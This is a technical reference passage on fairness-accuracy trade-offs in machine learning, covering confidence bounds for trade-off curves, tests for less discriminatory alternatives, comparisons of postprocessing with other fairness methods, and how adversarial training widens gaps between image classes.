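Taufiq and colleagues trained 40 models per curve for most of the methods they compared. Their own method needs one network, which they train with a technique called You Only Train Once (YOTO):

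1. The network receives λ as an extra input.
2. For each batch of training examples, the program draws a new λ between one millionth and 10, then updates the network to reduce the loss for that λ.
3. Two small auxiliary networks convert λ into a multiplier and a shift, which adjust values inside the main network. The same weights can therefore produce different predictions for different values of λ.
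4. After training, the analyst enters any λ and gets the corresponding classifier without further training.

The single network took about 105 minutes to train, compared with about 100 minutes for each of the 40 separate models. In theory, a large enough network does as well at every λ as a model trained for that λ alone, but it is hard to verify that a given network is large enough.

For the two tabular datasets, Adult and COMPAS, the main network was a logistic regression, and λ only scaled and shifted its final score. This can change who passes the threshold, but not the order in which the model ranks people, except by reversing it. The whole curve therefore comes from one ranking, which may explain why separately trained models sometimes did better on Adult.

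### How wide the intervals are

Taufiq and colleagues then use held-out cases to calculate confidence intervals for the accuracy and the fairness gap at each λ. One of their methods is Hoeffding's inequality, which is valid for any sample size and any population. With probability at least 1 − α, the true accuracy lies within

δ = √(ln(2/α) / (2n))

of the accuracy measured on n cases. For 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and ln(2/α) is 3.69. The half-width δ is therefore 4.3 points for 1,000 cases and 13.6 points for 100. Halving it takes four times as many cases, and getting it down to 1 point takes about 18,400.

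Fairness gaps are harder to estimate than overall accuracy because they depend on the smaller group. In the loan table at the start of this reference, the equal opportunity gap of 15 points compares 680 good borrowers in group A with 120 in group B. For 95% confidence in both true positive rates at once, each needs a 97.5% confidence interval. The half-widths are 5.7 points for group A and 13.5 for group B, which add up to 19.2, so the true gap could be anywhere from 0 to 34 points. Another 1,000 good borrowers from group A would reduce the total only to 17.1 points, while the same number from group B would reduce it to 10.1.

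Hoeffding's inequality gives wide intervals because it has to hold even for the most variable outcomes possible. An interval based on the normal distribution would run from about 7 to 23 points, which excludes zero. Taufiq and colleagues also tried this kind of interval and the bootstrap, which recalculates the gap on many random redraws of the sample. Both give narrower intervals, but their confidence levels are only approximate, and least reliable for small groups. Bernstein's inequality is valid at any sample size and gives narrower intervals when the variance is low.

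Taufiq and colleagues also suggest pairing each member of the smaller group with a random member of the larger one and averaging the differences. This requires one interval instead of two, but it discards everyone in the larger group who has no partner. For a parity gap with 500 people in each group, pairing reduces the Hoeffding half-width from 13.2 points to 12.1. With 900 people in one group and 100 in the other, it increases the half-width from 19.7 points to 27.2.

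Many organizations know the group membership of only a few people. Taufiq and colleagues simulated this with 50 labeled cases and at least 2,000 unlabeled ones, and used a second model to guess the group of each unlabeled case. When the guesses were less than 90% accurate, treating them as true groups gave intervals that missed many of the trade-offs measured with the real labels. To correct this, they use the 50 labeled cases to estimate how far the guesses distort the gap between groups, and add the uncertainty of that estimate to the interval. The corrected intervals were wider but much more reliable.

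### Why the lower limit is harder to find

Suppose a classifier has a measured accuracy of 80% and a measured gap of 10 points, and the held-out data show that its true accuracy is at least 78% and its true gap is at most 14 points. The smallest gap attainable with at least 78% accuracy is then no more than 14 points, because this classifier already achieves that. If each limit has 97.5% confidence, the conclusion has at least 95% confidence. The conclusion holds even if the classifier is badly trained, although a better classifier would give a tighter limit.

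The same data might show that the classifier's true accuracy is at most 82% and its true gap at least 6 points. A better-trained model with 82% accuracy might have a gap of only 1 point, so 6 points is not a lower limit for every model with that accuracy. A lower limit must hold for every model in the class, so a single classifier can't establish one the way it can establish an upper limit. Taufiq and colleagues therefore write the lower limit as 6 − Δ, where Δ is the amount by which the classifier's gap exceeds the smallest gap attainable at its accuracy. Calculating Δ would require knowing the target curve.

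The paper estimates Δ by training a few ordinary models, usually two, with random values of λ. If any of these models beats the YOTO curve, the largest margin becomes the estimate. For equalized odds on Adult, 54% of the separately trained models were below the lower limit before this adjustment and none were afterward. For equalized odds on COMPAS, the paper makes two claims that can hardly both be true. It reports that 80% of the separately trained models were below the limit even with five extra models, but also that the YOTO network did better than most of the alternatives.

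A theorem in the paper shows that Δ shrinks toward zero as the training data grow, but the theorem assumes that the model has the smallest gap on the training data possible for its accuracy. A network trained on smooth stand-ins may not meet this assumption. More data would then reduce only one of the three sources of error described above, so the lower limit is best read as an informed guess.

Taufiq and colleagues also tested the intervals on synthetic data, for which they could calculate the true curve, and all four kinds of interval contained it. This was an easy test because the data had a single feature and the true curve came from rules that apply one cutoff to that feature, a kind of rule their network could learn.

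The upper limits help determine whether a fairness method is really worse than the alternatives. One method trains a second network to guess people's groups from the first network's predictions, and penalizes the first network when the guesses succeed. Across four datasets and three fairness measures, 45% of its models were above the upper limit. The share fell to 20% after Taufiq and colleagues allowed for sampling error in the models' own scores. For a postprocessing method, it fell from 35% to 23%. Some of the apparent failures could therefore have been noise, but a substantial number were not.

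The curves differed greatly between datasets. On CelebA, where the task is to detect smiles in celebrity photographs, the parity gap between men and women rose sharply once accuracy passed 90%, while on Adult and COMPAS it rose gradually. A fixed limit on the gap, such as 10 points, would therefore reduce accuracy much more in some applications than in others.

The 95% guarantee applies to each point on the curve separately, so with 20 points, up to one interval will miss the true value on average.

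### Estimating the limit from outcome probabilities

Sharma and colleagues estimate the lowest error that any rule with access to each person's group could achieve within a fairness limit. They need only each person's group and probability c of a positive outcome, not the person's features or a model trained for fairness.

Without a fairness limit, the best rule is wrong about each person with probability c or 1 − c, whichever is smaller, so the lowest possible error rate is the average of that smaller value over everyone. For the 200 loan applicants, this is (90 × 0.2 + 110 × 0.3)/200 = 25.5%, which matches the accuracy of 74.5% calculated earlier.

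With a fairness limit, the best rule uses the group thresholds derived in the section on fairness theory. These depend on t, the accuracy given up per unit reduction in the gap. The estimate has four steps:

1. Split the records at random into two parts.
2. Use the first part to estimate each group's share of the population. For equal opportunity, estimate the share of the population that belongs to each group and has a positive outcome. These shares determine the thresholds for any given t.
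3. Apply the thresholds to the second part and calculate the expected error and the gap.
4. Adjust t until the gap is close to the limit. The signed gap never rises as t increases, so the program can repeatedly halve the range of possible values.

Even the true positive rate can be estimated without observed outcomes, using each person's probability of a positive outcome. Suppose four people in a group have probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, and people above a threshold of 0.5 are approved. The expected number of positives is 0.9 + 0.7 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 2.2 in the group and 0.9 + 0.7 = 1.6 among those approved, so the estimated true positive rate is 1.6 / 2.2, or about 73%.

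Sharma and colleagues prove that the estimates approach the true values as the number of records grows, provided that the probabilities are exact and vary smoothly within each group. Small groups are again the main difficulty. For demographic parity with a t of 0.05, if a group makes up half of the population, their bound guarantees with 95% confidence that the group's threshold is within 0.01 of its true value when the first part contains about 880 records. If the group makes up a tenth, the bound requires about 550,000 records, because the required number grows with the fourth power of one over the group's share. The bound covers the worst case, so far fewer records may be enough in practice.

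These guarantees apply to a value of t chosen in advance. The search in step 4 chooses t using the data, so the guarantees don't strictly cover its results. Sharma and colleagues point out that an analyst could avoid this problem by searching a fixed list of values and correcting for its length.

### When the probabilities are themselves estimates

Lenders would have to take the probabilities from a model, and errors in the model can push the estimated limit in either direction.

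The estimated limit is too pessimistic when the model lacks useful information. Suppose half of the applicants have a true probability of repaying of 0.9 and the other half 0.3, but the model can't tell them apart and gives everyone 0.6. These predictions are right on average, but they give an estimated lowest error of 40%, when the true figure is (10% + 30%)/2 = 20%. The estimate is the lowest error for rules that use only the model's score, so a lender with better data could do better.

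An overconfident model makes the estimated limit too optimistic. If the true probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3 but the model outputs 0.9 and 0.1, the estimated lowest error is 10% instead of the true 30%. Even the best possible classifier would then appear to be far from the frontier.

Sharma and colleagues tested their method on three kinds of data. For a synthetic dataset, they calculated exact probabilities. For CIFAR-10H, a set of images labeled by many people, they used the share of people who chose each label. For Adult, they used the predictions of a logistic regression. In all three cases, their estimated curve had a lower error at a given gap than the fairness methods they compared it with, and it varied least across five runs. The exception was MIFPO, whose curve for demographic parity was lower in almost every case. Sharma and colleagues explain that MIFPO calculates a lower bound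 that may not be attainable.

Sharma and colleagues describe their estimate as robust to noisy probabilities, but the Adult result is weak evidence for this. A true limit must lie below the curves of all real classifiers, but an estimate from overconfident probabilities would also lie below them. A better test would add realistic errors to the probabilities and compare the resulting estimate with a known limit. They leave the theory of noisy probabilities to future work.

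### Testing for a less discriminatory alternative

A court or regulator may only need to know whether an existing rule could be improved. In US employment law, if a selection process disadvantages a protected group, the employer can defend it by showing that the business needs it. A challenger can still win by showing that another process would meet the same need with less disparity. *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Liu and Molinari, 2024) presents a statistical test for whether a less discriminatory alternative exists.

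Each possible rule can be plotted as a point, with one group's error on each axis, and unfairness can be measured as the difference between the two errors. An alternative qualifies only if it dominates the existing rule, meaning that it is no worse on either group's error or on the difference, and better on at least one of the three. Suppose the existing rule has an error of 12% for group A and 20% for group B. A rule with errors of 12% and 18% would qualify. A rule with errors of 13% and 15% would not, because its error for group A is one point higher, even though the difference falls from 8 points to 2.

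Because a lender can choose between two rules at random, the attainable points form a convex set, one with no dents. The straight lines that touch its edge therefore describe it completely. To find such a line, the analyst chooses a weight for each group's error and calculates the lowest weighted sum that any rule can reach. For each applicant, the best rule makes the decision with the lower weighted expected loss given the applicant's features. The analyst estimates both expected losses from the data and averages the lower one over the sample. Repeating this for all weights, including negative ones, traces the whole edge.

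The improvements on the existing rule form a second convex set. If the existing rule is on the frontier, the two sets touch but don't overlap, so a straight line can separate them. Otherwise they overlap and no line can. The test statistic measures how far the estimated sets are from being separable. A value too large to be explained by chance is evidence that a better alternative exists.

The test assumes that the existing rule is on the frontier, so a challenger must provide evidence that it isn't. With few records, the test may miss a large possible improvement, so a result that isn't statistically significant is poor evidence that the employer's rule is the best available. A significant result is evidence that a better rule exists, but the employer might not be able to use it. The set of attainable points includes every rule that uses the same features, even complicated rules and rules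 that rely on lotteries.

Liu and Molinari also provide a test of whether banning group membership as an input makes every point on the frontier worse. According to the theory they build on, this happens when each group has the lower error under the rule that is best for it. Suppose that, without using group membership, the best rule for group A has errors of 10% for A and 15% for B, while the best rule for group B has errors of 14% for A and 12% for B. Each group has the lower error under its own best rule, so a ban would make the whole frontier worse. If group B had the higher error under both rules, a ban might still be reasonable for someone who cares mainly about equality.

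The confidence levels of these tests are correct only in large samples and under technical conditions. In the 2024 draft, the expected losses must vary smoothly with the features, and the required smoothness increases with the number of features. With 20 features, the losses must be differentiable at least 30 times, which nobody can check in real data. A 2025 revision by Liu and Molinari instead uses debiased machine learning, which corrects the final estimate so that small errors in the estimated losses have little effect on it. This approach also allows more flexible prediction models.

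Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, extend the framework to cases where accuracy and fairness are measured differently, such as accuracy by error rates and fairness by approval rates. Their methods also work when outcome data exist only for accepted applicants. They have not yet published an application to real data.

### How estimation error affects each group

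*The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney, 2025, revised October 2026) examines how far a model trained on limited data falls short of the frontier and which group bears the loss. It considers a single linear model that must serve two groups whose outcomes depend on the features in different ways. Under the common interpretation of the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, lenders may not use different predictive models for different groups. The same interpretation would probably rule out the group thresholds behind Sharma and colleagues' limit. Without such thresholds, closing a gap can reduce accuracy far more, as in the earlier loan example, so a US lender may be unable to get close to that limit.

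Estimation error can affect the groups unequally. Suppose one feature has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 in both groups. Apart from random noise, the outcome rises by 1 per unit of the feature in group A and by 3 in group B. If both groups' errors count equally, the best shared slope is 2. Using it instead of each group's own slope adds (2 − 1)² = 1 to group A's average squared error and (2 − 3)² = 1 to group B's.

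Suppose the training sample gives a slope of 2.2. The added error becomes 1.44 for group A and 0.64 for group B. The average rises by only 0.04, but group A's error rises by 0.44 while group B's falls by 0.36. A developer who monitored only the overall error would see almost no change. Another sample might have given a slope of 1.8 and favored group A, so in this example neither group is at a disadvantage before the sample is drawn. Fallah and colleagues show that in general one group can expect to lose more, for example because its features vary more.

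They also work out how to divide a fixed sampling budget between the groups. If the developer already knows how the features are distributed in each group, perhaps from a large file of applications without outcomes, the only uncertainty is about how the features relate to the outcome. The best plan then takes more observations from groups that have more weight in the objective, noisier outcomes or more variable features. With one feature, each group's sample should be proportional to

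weight × standard deviation of the feature × standard deviation of the noise.

If the feature's standard deviation is twice as large in group A as in group B and everything else is equal, the best split of 900 observations is 600 from group A and 300 from group B.

A developer who doesn't know how the features are distributed faces a second source of error. Suppose the sample in the example overstates the variance of group A's feature by 20%. The shared slope becomes (1.2 × 1 + 1 × 3)/2.2 = 1.91 instead of 2, even if the estimates of both groups' own slopes are perfect. If both groups had a slope of 2, the same mistake would have no effect. This error therefore matters more when the groups differ more. For very different groups, Fallah and colleagues recommend samples of similar size, even if one group has more weight in the objective.

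These results hold for linear models that minimize squared error. The sampling advice minimizes the worst-case loss, so another split could be better for a particular population. Fallah and colleagues find the same two sources of error in logistic regression, which lenders use to predict yes-or-no outcomes, but the formulas there are approximate. Their main guarantee is that, with high probability, all the estimated models are simultaneously close to their targets on the frontier, and the distance shrinks with the square root of each group's sample size.

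### Comparing the four approaches

| | Rules considered | Fairness measure | Main assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taufiq and colleagues | Models of a chosen type | Parity, equal opportunity or equalized odds gap | For the lower limit, a good estimate of Δ | Upper limit valid at any sample size with Hoeffding's or Bernstein's inequality; one point at a time |
| Sharma and colleagues | Any rule that knows the group | Parity or equal opportunity gap | Exact probabilities that vary smoothly | Bounds on the error for a fixed t |
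| Liu and Molinari | Any rule that uses the given features | Difference between the groups' errors | Smooth data and good estimates of expected losses | Correct rate of false alarms in large samples |
| Fallah and colleagues | One linear model for both groups | Difference between the groups' squared errors | Linear relationships | Bounds for finite samples along the whole frontier |

The estimates measure different things, so they can differ without any of them being wrong. A model above Taufiq and colleagues' upper limit is probably worse than another model of the same type, so its developer has a reason to improve the training. A model that falls short of Sharma and colleagues' limit may already be the best its developer can legally use. Liu and Molinari's test is the most direct for a dispute about an existing rule, as long as both sides accept its definition of an improvement. Fallah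 and colleagues' results are most useful before data collection, when a developer can still decide how many people to sample from each group.

All four approaches cover only fairness and accuracy. Efficiency would be fairly easy to add, because a developer can count a model's parameters or operations without sampling error. Robustness would be harder. Taufiq and colleagues' upper limit works because held-out data can show that a model reaches a certain accuracy. Testing a model with attacks can't show that it reaches a certain robust accuracy, so even the easier of the two limits would require certificates.

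## Experiments comparing fairness methods on tabular data

Developers can try to make a model fairer at three stages. Preprocessing changes the training data, for example by removing the correlation between race and the other features. Inprocessing changes how the model is trained, often by adding a penalty for unfairness. Postprocessing leaves the trained model's scores unchanged and chooses a separate decision threshold for each group. Because postprocessing is simple, many researchers assumed that the other approaches could do better. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes inprocessing as typically giving the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness.

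In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) trained 11,000 models to compare fairness methods. On each dataset, they took the most accurate model and adjusted its thresholds to reach different levels of fairness. At each level, the adjusted model was at least as accurate as every other model they had trained, within the margin of error.

### How the experiment worked

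Five of the prediction tasks use data from the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau runs. They predict income, employment, health insurance, commuting time and whether a person has recently moved, and each has between 0.6 and 2.3 million records. Cruz and Hardt ran each task twice, once with four racial groups (White, Black, Asian and other) and once with only White and Black people. They also ran one task on MEPS, a smaller survey of medical spending, for a total of 11 scenarios.

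In each scenario they trained 50 models for each of 20 combinations of learner and fairness method. The learners were logistic regression, neural networks, random forests (which average many decision trees) and gradient boosting (which adds trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones). Four combinations used a learner with no fairness method, and the other 16 paired a learner with one of five preprocessing or inprocessing methods. The 50 models for each combination had different, randomly chosen hyperparameters, which are settings fixed before training, such as the number of trees.

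Cruz and Hardt measured unfairness by the equalized odds gap, the largest difference between any two groups in either the true positive rate or the false positive rate. They chose the best model and its thresholds on one set of held-out data and tested them on another.

Gradient boosting produced the most accurate model on all five census tasks. On three of them, that model combined gradient boosting with a fairness method, and Cruz and Hardt had reset its thresholds to maximize accuracy. Fairness methods can therefore sometimes produce better scores, and a developer who tried only ordinary training would have missed those three models. The difference in accuracy might have been small, since the ordinary models and the reset fairness models had similar accuracy on the income task.

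The gap depended heavily on the number of groups. The most accurate income model had a gap of 38 points with four groups but 16 with two. On the employment and moving tasks, the gap with two groups was below 1 point, so a fairness method had almost no gap to reduce.

### Two errors in earlier comparisons

Cruz and Hardt argue that many earlier studies underrated postprocessing because they made one or both of two errors.

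Comparisons of fairness methods can be misleading when the methods use different base models. If researchers combine a new fairness method with gradient boosting and compare it with a postprocessed logistic regression, the new method may perform better only because gradient boosting is the more accurate base model.

Comparisons can also mislead when the methods reach different degrees of fairness. Preprocessing and inprocessing usually leave some gap between groups, while popular postprocessing software enforced exact equality. A method that leaves a gap of 8 points has an easier task than one that must close the gap, so its higher accuracy doesn't show that it is better.

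Exact equality is especially demanding for equalized odds, which requires the same true and false positive rates in every group. The groups that the model predicts well are limited to rates that the worst-predicted group can also reach. Because each threshold gives a group only one pair of rates, matching them may require deciding some cases in the better-predicted groups at random. Cruz and Hardt instead let the rates differ by up to a chosen limit and use linear programming to find the most accurate thresholds within that limit. In one of their examples, a limit of 5 percentage points was enough to make random decisions unnecessary.

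### Unprocessing, with three models

Their remedy for both errors is **unprocessing**, which takes a model trained for fairness and resets its group thresholds to whatever values give the highest accuracy. Here is an invented example:

| Model | Accuracy | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|
| A, from ordinary training | 82% | 30 points |
| A′, which is A postprocessed to exact equality | 78% | 0 |
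| B, trained with a fairness method | 80% | 8 points |

None of the three dominates another, so a study that plotted them might present B as a compromise that postprocessing can't offer. Unprocessing allows a fairer comparison:

1. Keep B's scores, but choose the most accurate threshold for each group. Suppose this gives a model B* with an accuracy of 81% and a gap of 28 points.
2. Compare B* with A. Neither has a fairness constraint now, and A is more accurate by 1 point, so A has the better scores for this purpose.
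3. Postprocess A until its gap is 8 points, the same as B's. Suppose its accuracy is then 80.6%. This version of A dominates B.

If B* had turned out to be 83% accurate, the developer should have postprocessed B* instead of A.

Step 2 doesn't guarantee step 3, because the more accurate of two models could lose more accuracy under a fairness constraint. Cruz and Hardt's main finding is that this didn't happen in their data. There was a theoretical reason to expect this, because Hardt and colleagues had proved in 2016 that if a model's scores are close to the true probabilities, postprocessing them is close to the best any method can do. *Meta Optimality for Demographic Parity Constrained Regression via Post-Processing* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for models that predict a number under demographic parity, and advises practitioners to concentrate on improving the ordinary model.

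### Training time

Exponentiated gradient, one of the most successful inprocessing methods in the experiment, took about ten times as long to train as gradient boosting alone. It trains the base learner repeatedly on reweighted data and combines the results. Across the datasets, it and a related method, grid search, took ten to a hundred times as long as the base learner. FairGBM, which builds the fairness constraint into gradient boosting, added relatively little time. Postprocessing usually took a few seconds to solve for the thresholds, plus the time to score the data.

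A fairness method can appear better than it is because it uses more computation. Suppose an ordinary model has an accuracy of 80%, which falls to 78% when postprocessing reduces its fairness gap to 5 points. A slower fairness method that combines ten models reaches 79% at the same gap, so it appears to be one point more accurate. But if combining ten ordinary models would give 81% accuracy, or 79% after postprocessing to that gap, the whole gain came from combining models. Cruz and Hardt suggest that a similar effect may explain why some fairness methods had higher test accuracy than ordinary gradient boosting.

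They gave each combination the same number of models rather than the same computing time, which favored the slow methods. Postprocessing still matched or beat them, although on one task it started from a model that itself came from grid search.

### Where postprocessing can fail

Cruz and Hardt tested only tabular data and only equalized odds. Scores from image or text models may be further from the true probabilities. On MEPS, their smallest dataset, the confidence intervals were wide enough to hide moderate differences between methods.

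There are also known counterexamples, which Cruz and Hardt credit to Woodworth and colleagues (2017). This invented case shows how postprocessing can fail when a model gives only yes-or-no answers. Half of all people have a positive outcome. Group membership matches the outcome 95% of the time (group A is usually positive and group B usually negative), and a test matches it 90% of the time in both groups. When the two disagree, group membership is more often right, so the most accurate rule approves everyone in group A and nobody in group B, and is right 95% of the time.

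If the developer keeps only these yes-or-no answers, postprocessing cannot distinguish between members of the same group. It can then equalize the error rates only by approving the same random share of each group, which is right 50% of the time. A rule that ignored group membership and followed the test would satisfy equalized odds with 90% accuracy.

The problem disappears if the model keeps its probabilities. In group A, the probability is 99% for people who pass the test and 68% for those who fail it. In group B, the probabilities are 32% and 1%. Thresholds of 80% for group A and 20% for group B approve exactly the people who pass. Cruz and Hardt found no counterexample among their 11,000 models, perhaps because gradient boosting gives good probabilities on tabular data.

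A more practical limit is that postprocessing requires each person's group label at the time of the decision, which the law may forbid, as US lending law probably does. Many inprocessing methods need group labels only during training, so they may still be available. *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification* (2024) gives a version of postprocessing for decision-makers who can't use group membership, but that restriction can greatly increase the loss of accuracy, as in the earlier loan example.

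### Random variation

A model's position on a fairness plot also depends on chance. d'Alosio and Moussa (2026), in *FairRF*, repeated their experiments on 20 random splits of each dataset into training and test data. For tuned random forests with no fairness method, the averages and standard deviations, in percentage points, were:

| Dataset and attribute | Records | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Equal opportunity gap |
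|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, race | 45,222 | 84.1 ± 0.2 | 10.2 ± 0.6 | 4.9 ± 2.4 |
| MEPS, race | 15,830 | 85.9 ± 0.3 | 9.4 ± 0.8 | 9.1 ± 3.3 |
| COMPAS, race | 6,172 | 64.9 ± 0.9 | 15.0 ± 2.0 | 9.5 ± 3.2 |
| German credit, age | 1,000 | 75.4 ± 1.9 | 12.8 ± 4.0 | 6.3 ± 4.8 |

On Adult, the equal opportunity gap varied 12 times as much as accuracy across splits. Researchers who use a single split could easily mistake a 2-point change in this gap for the effect of a fairness method.

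Results can vary even when the data split stays the same, because training involves random choices. Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, trained a small neural network on the census income task 50 times. Fairness varied much more than overall performance, mainly because of the order in which the network saw the training examples. The fairness scores of runs with the same order but different starting weights rose and fell together, with an average correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.04 for runs with the same starting weights but different orders.

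The examples seen most recently in training had the greatest influence, and predictions for women with high incomes, the rarest group in the data, changed most often. One more pass through the same data in a carefully chosen order made the network about as fair as established fairness methods did. A different order made it less fair with little change in overall performance, so a developer could make a model look better or worse without changing the data or the method.

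The size of the seed effect differs greatly between systems. *Fairness via Representation Neutralization* (2021) reports standard deviations of only about half a point, for both accuracy and fairness, over five seeds on a fixed split of MEPS. In *Fairness Theatre* (2026), a study of postprocessing in an early warning system, no group's error rates moved by more than half a point over 20 seeds. But *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) found that results for the group a speech model served worst varied 2.7 times as widely across seeds as the confidence interval from a single run would suggest. Such an interval leaves out the randomness of training because it comes from resampling only the test data. Cruz and Hardt also compute their intervals this way, so these may be too narrow.

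### Hyperparameters and selection

Hyperparameters can affect fairness as much as a dedicated fairness method does. *Promoting Fairness through Hyperparameter Optimization* (Cruz, Saleiro and colleagues, 2021) compared hyperparameter searches that optimized for both fairness and performance with searches that optimized for performance alone. Including fairness produced models that were on average 111% fairer by the paper's measure and 6% worse in performance, with no extra training compute. A study that tunes its own method but leaves the alternatives at their default settings may therefore be measuring the benefit of tuning.

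Ganesh, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Different Horses for Different Courses*, reexamined a benchmark that had compared seven inprocessing methods under one group of settings and rated HSIC the best. Other methods matched or beat HSIC when the batch size, learning rate and network design were changed. After a search over these settings, several methods were competitive on almost every dataset, and all seven were competitive on the German credit dataset. The comparison didn't include postprocessing, so the study doesn't directly test Cruz and Hardt's claim, but it suggests that some published differences between fairness methods come from the settings.

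On the Adult dataset, 17% of people received different predictions from models that had similar accuracy after ordinary training. Across the fairness methods, this share ranged from 28% to 47%. Two developers who used the same method could therefore report similar accuracy but make different decisions about many of the same people.

Choosing the model with the best test result creates another error. Suppose 50 models are equally fair, but their measured fairness gaps vary independently by chance, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The model with the smallest measured gap will look about 4.5 points fairer than it is. Models that share a test set tend to have similar errors, so the effect is usually smaller, but it always makes the chosen model look fairer than it is.

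Schelter, He and colleagues (2019), in *FairPrep*, found that an influential benchmark had made the mistake of choosing hyperparameters by their results on the test data. The benchmark had also tuned the fairness methods but not the base models used with preprocessing and postprocessing. When Schelter and colleagues tuned those base models in 1,344 runs on the German credit dataset, accuracy often rose and fairness often varied less. Agrawal, Bischl and colleagues (2020), in *Debiasing classifiers*, found that fairness methods often fail on new data, where enforcing a fairness constraint partially can work better than enforcing it fully.

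### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Postprocessing looks less favorable in recent benchmarks, but the three largest comparisons here did not use unprocessing, so they don't correct for both errors that Cruz and Hardt identified.

FairRF searches for random forests that balance accuracy and demographic parity well. It varies the forest's hyperparameters and flips the recorded race, sex or age group of some people in the training data. d'Alosio and Moussa compared it with 26 baselines in 11 scenarios, counting how often each method produced an undominated result. The best method depended on the fairness measure. Reweighting the training data for logistic regression did best on demographic parity. Postprocessed random forests did best on average odds, which averages the differences between groups in true and false positive rates. This makes it the measure closest to what the postprocessing was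 designed to equalize. No method was clearly best on equal opportunity.

This partly supports Cruz and Hardt, since postprocessing did best on the measure closest to the criterion it targets. A proper test on demographic parity would have chosen thresholds to meet that criterion. The version of postprocessing in the study also changes yes-or-no predictions instead of setting thresholds on scores, so it discards the score information that made postprocessing succeed in the counterexample above.

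FairRF did well when d'Alosio and Moussa measured performance by accuracy or by a related measure that counts true and false positives and negatives. On Adult, with race as the protected attribute, it had an accuracy of 85.5% and a parity gap of 7.3 points, compared with 84.1% and 10.2 points for the tuned random forest. The higher accuracy suggests that part of the benefit came from finding a better model. However, d'Alosio and Moussa say in one place that the search scored candidates on validation data, and in another that it scored them on test data. If it used the test data, FairRF's results are too favorable.

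Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) covered far more datasets in *Bias Begins with Data*, training 5,440 models with seven fairness methods and an ordinary baseline on 136 combinations of dataset and protected attribute. The rankings changed from one combination to another, no method was consistently best, and many of the methods' effects were no larger than 1 point. Learned fair representations often ranked well, although the method had lost a lot of accuracy in Cruz and Hardt's experiment. But Simson and colleagues applied group thresholds only to logistic regression, so their results don't show how postprocessing would have ranked with a stronger base model.

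In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) tested only postprocessing, on eight evaluations drawn from seven data sources. Postprocessing reduced the demographic parity gap in only 9 of the 14 cases where the gap had exceeded 20 points. Four of the five failures were due to tiny groups. The COMPAS test data, for example, included only one Native American defendant, so the prediction for that one person could determine the measured gap. When Narla excluded groups with fewer than 30 test records, postprocessing helped in 13 of the 14 cases.

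The remaining failure was a random forest that predicted students' results. Narla had chosen the thresholds on the forest's training data, which the forest had fitted perfectly, so its scores on that data were a poor guide to its scores on new students. The parity gap rose from 23.5 points to 36.3 with these thresholds, but fell to 0.7 points with thresholds chosen on held-out data.

Postprocessing widened the gap in three of the four cases where it was originally below 5 points. This suggests that developers should check for a meaningful gap before trying to remove it. Narla also found that accuracy fell sharply in some cases, by up to 15.9 points on a law school dataset. But the original models used the standard threshold, while the postprocessed ones were optimized for balanced accuracy, and this change could have lowered ordinary accuracy even without a fairness constraint.

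*Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) found that fairness methods for tabular data typically lowered the privileged group's rates of both correct and incorrect positive predictions and raised the other group's. Separate thresholds for each group have the same effect, which may be one reason more complicated methods have trouble beating them. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) found that conventional fairness methods consistently outperformed methods based on large language models on tabular data.

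## Experiments that vary robustness and fairness together

The fairness experiments in the previous section used unaltered inputs. Others test how adversarial training affects fairness, and how fairness training affects a model's resistance to attack. Many of these experiments measure gaps between output classes, such as cats and cars, rather than between groups of people, such as women and men. A class gap can put people at risk, for example if attacks can make a car's camera system miss pedestrians but not most other objects. But it doesn't show that a model treats one group of people worse than another, and results for classes may not carry over to groups.

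### Gaps between classes of images

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, compared ordinary and adversarial training on CIFAR-10, which has the same number of images in each of its ten classes. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 8/255, the usual limit. These are the results for the two classes with the highest error after ordinary training and the two with the lowest:

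| Class | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 88.7% | 65.2% | 17.3% |
| Dog | 90.0% | 73.1% | 33.6% |
| Ship | 96.5% | 93.6% | 59.2% |
| Car | 98.2% | 93.9% | 65.7% |

After ordinary training, robust accuracy was zero in all four classes. Adversarial training raised it in every class but also created a 48-point gap between cars and cats. On clean images, the accuracy gap between the two grew from 9.5 to 28.7 points.

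Adversarial training raised the error rate for cats from 11.3% to 34.8% and for cars from 1.8% to 6.1%, so both roughly tripled. The wider gap between the classes might therefore be a side effect of more errors overall. Xu and colleagues consider this possibility and answer it with a constructed example in which adversarial training widens the gap but hardly changes average accuracy.

A version with one feature and two equally common classes shows how. In the compact class, the feature has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In the spread-out class, it has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2. The most accurate cutoff is 1.66, with errors of 4.8% for the compact class and 12.1% for the spread-out class. If an attacker can move each case by 0.5, the cutoff with the highest robust accuracy is 1.92, and the errors on unaltered cases become 2.8% and 14.9%. The average error rises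 only from 8.5% to 8.8%, but the gap between the classes grows from 7.3 points to 12.1. The gap grows because the compact class has more cases at the edge of the attacker's reach, so moving the cutoff away from that class protects more cases than it exposes in the other.

Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, found a similar pattern on CIFAR-10. The clean accuracy of the worst class was about 9 points below average after ordinary training and about 30 points below after adversarial training. Different network designs did badly on the same classes, so Benz and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the images. Cats and dogs look alike, and a network mistakes each for the other about equally often. The worst class was cats under adversarial attack, but dogs under most kinds of random damage, such as frost and pixelation.

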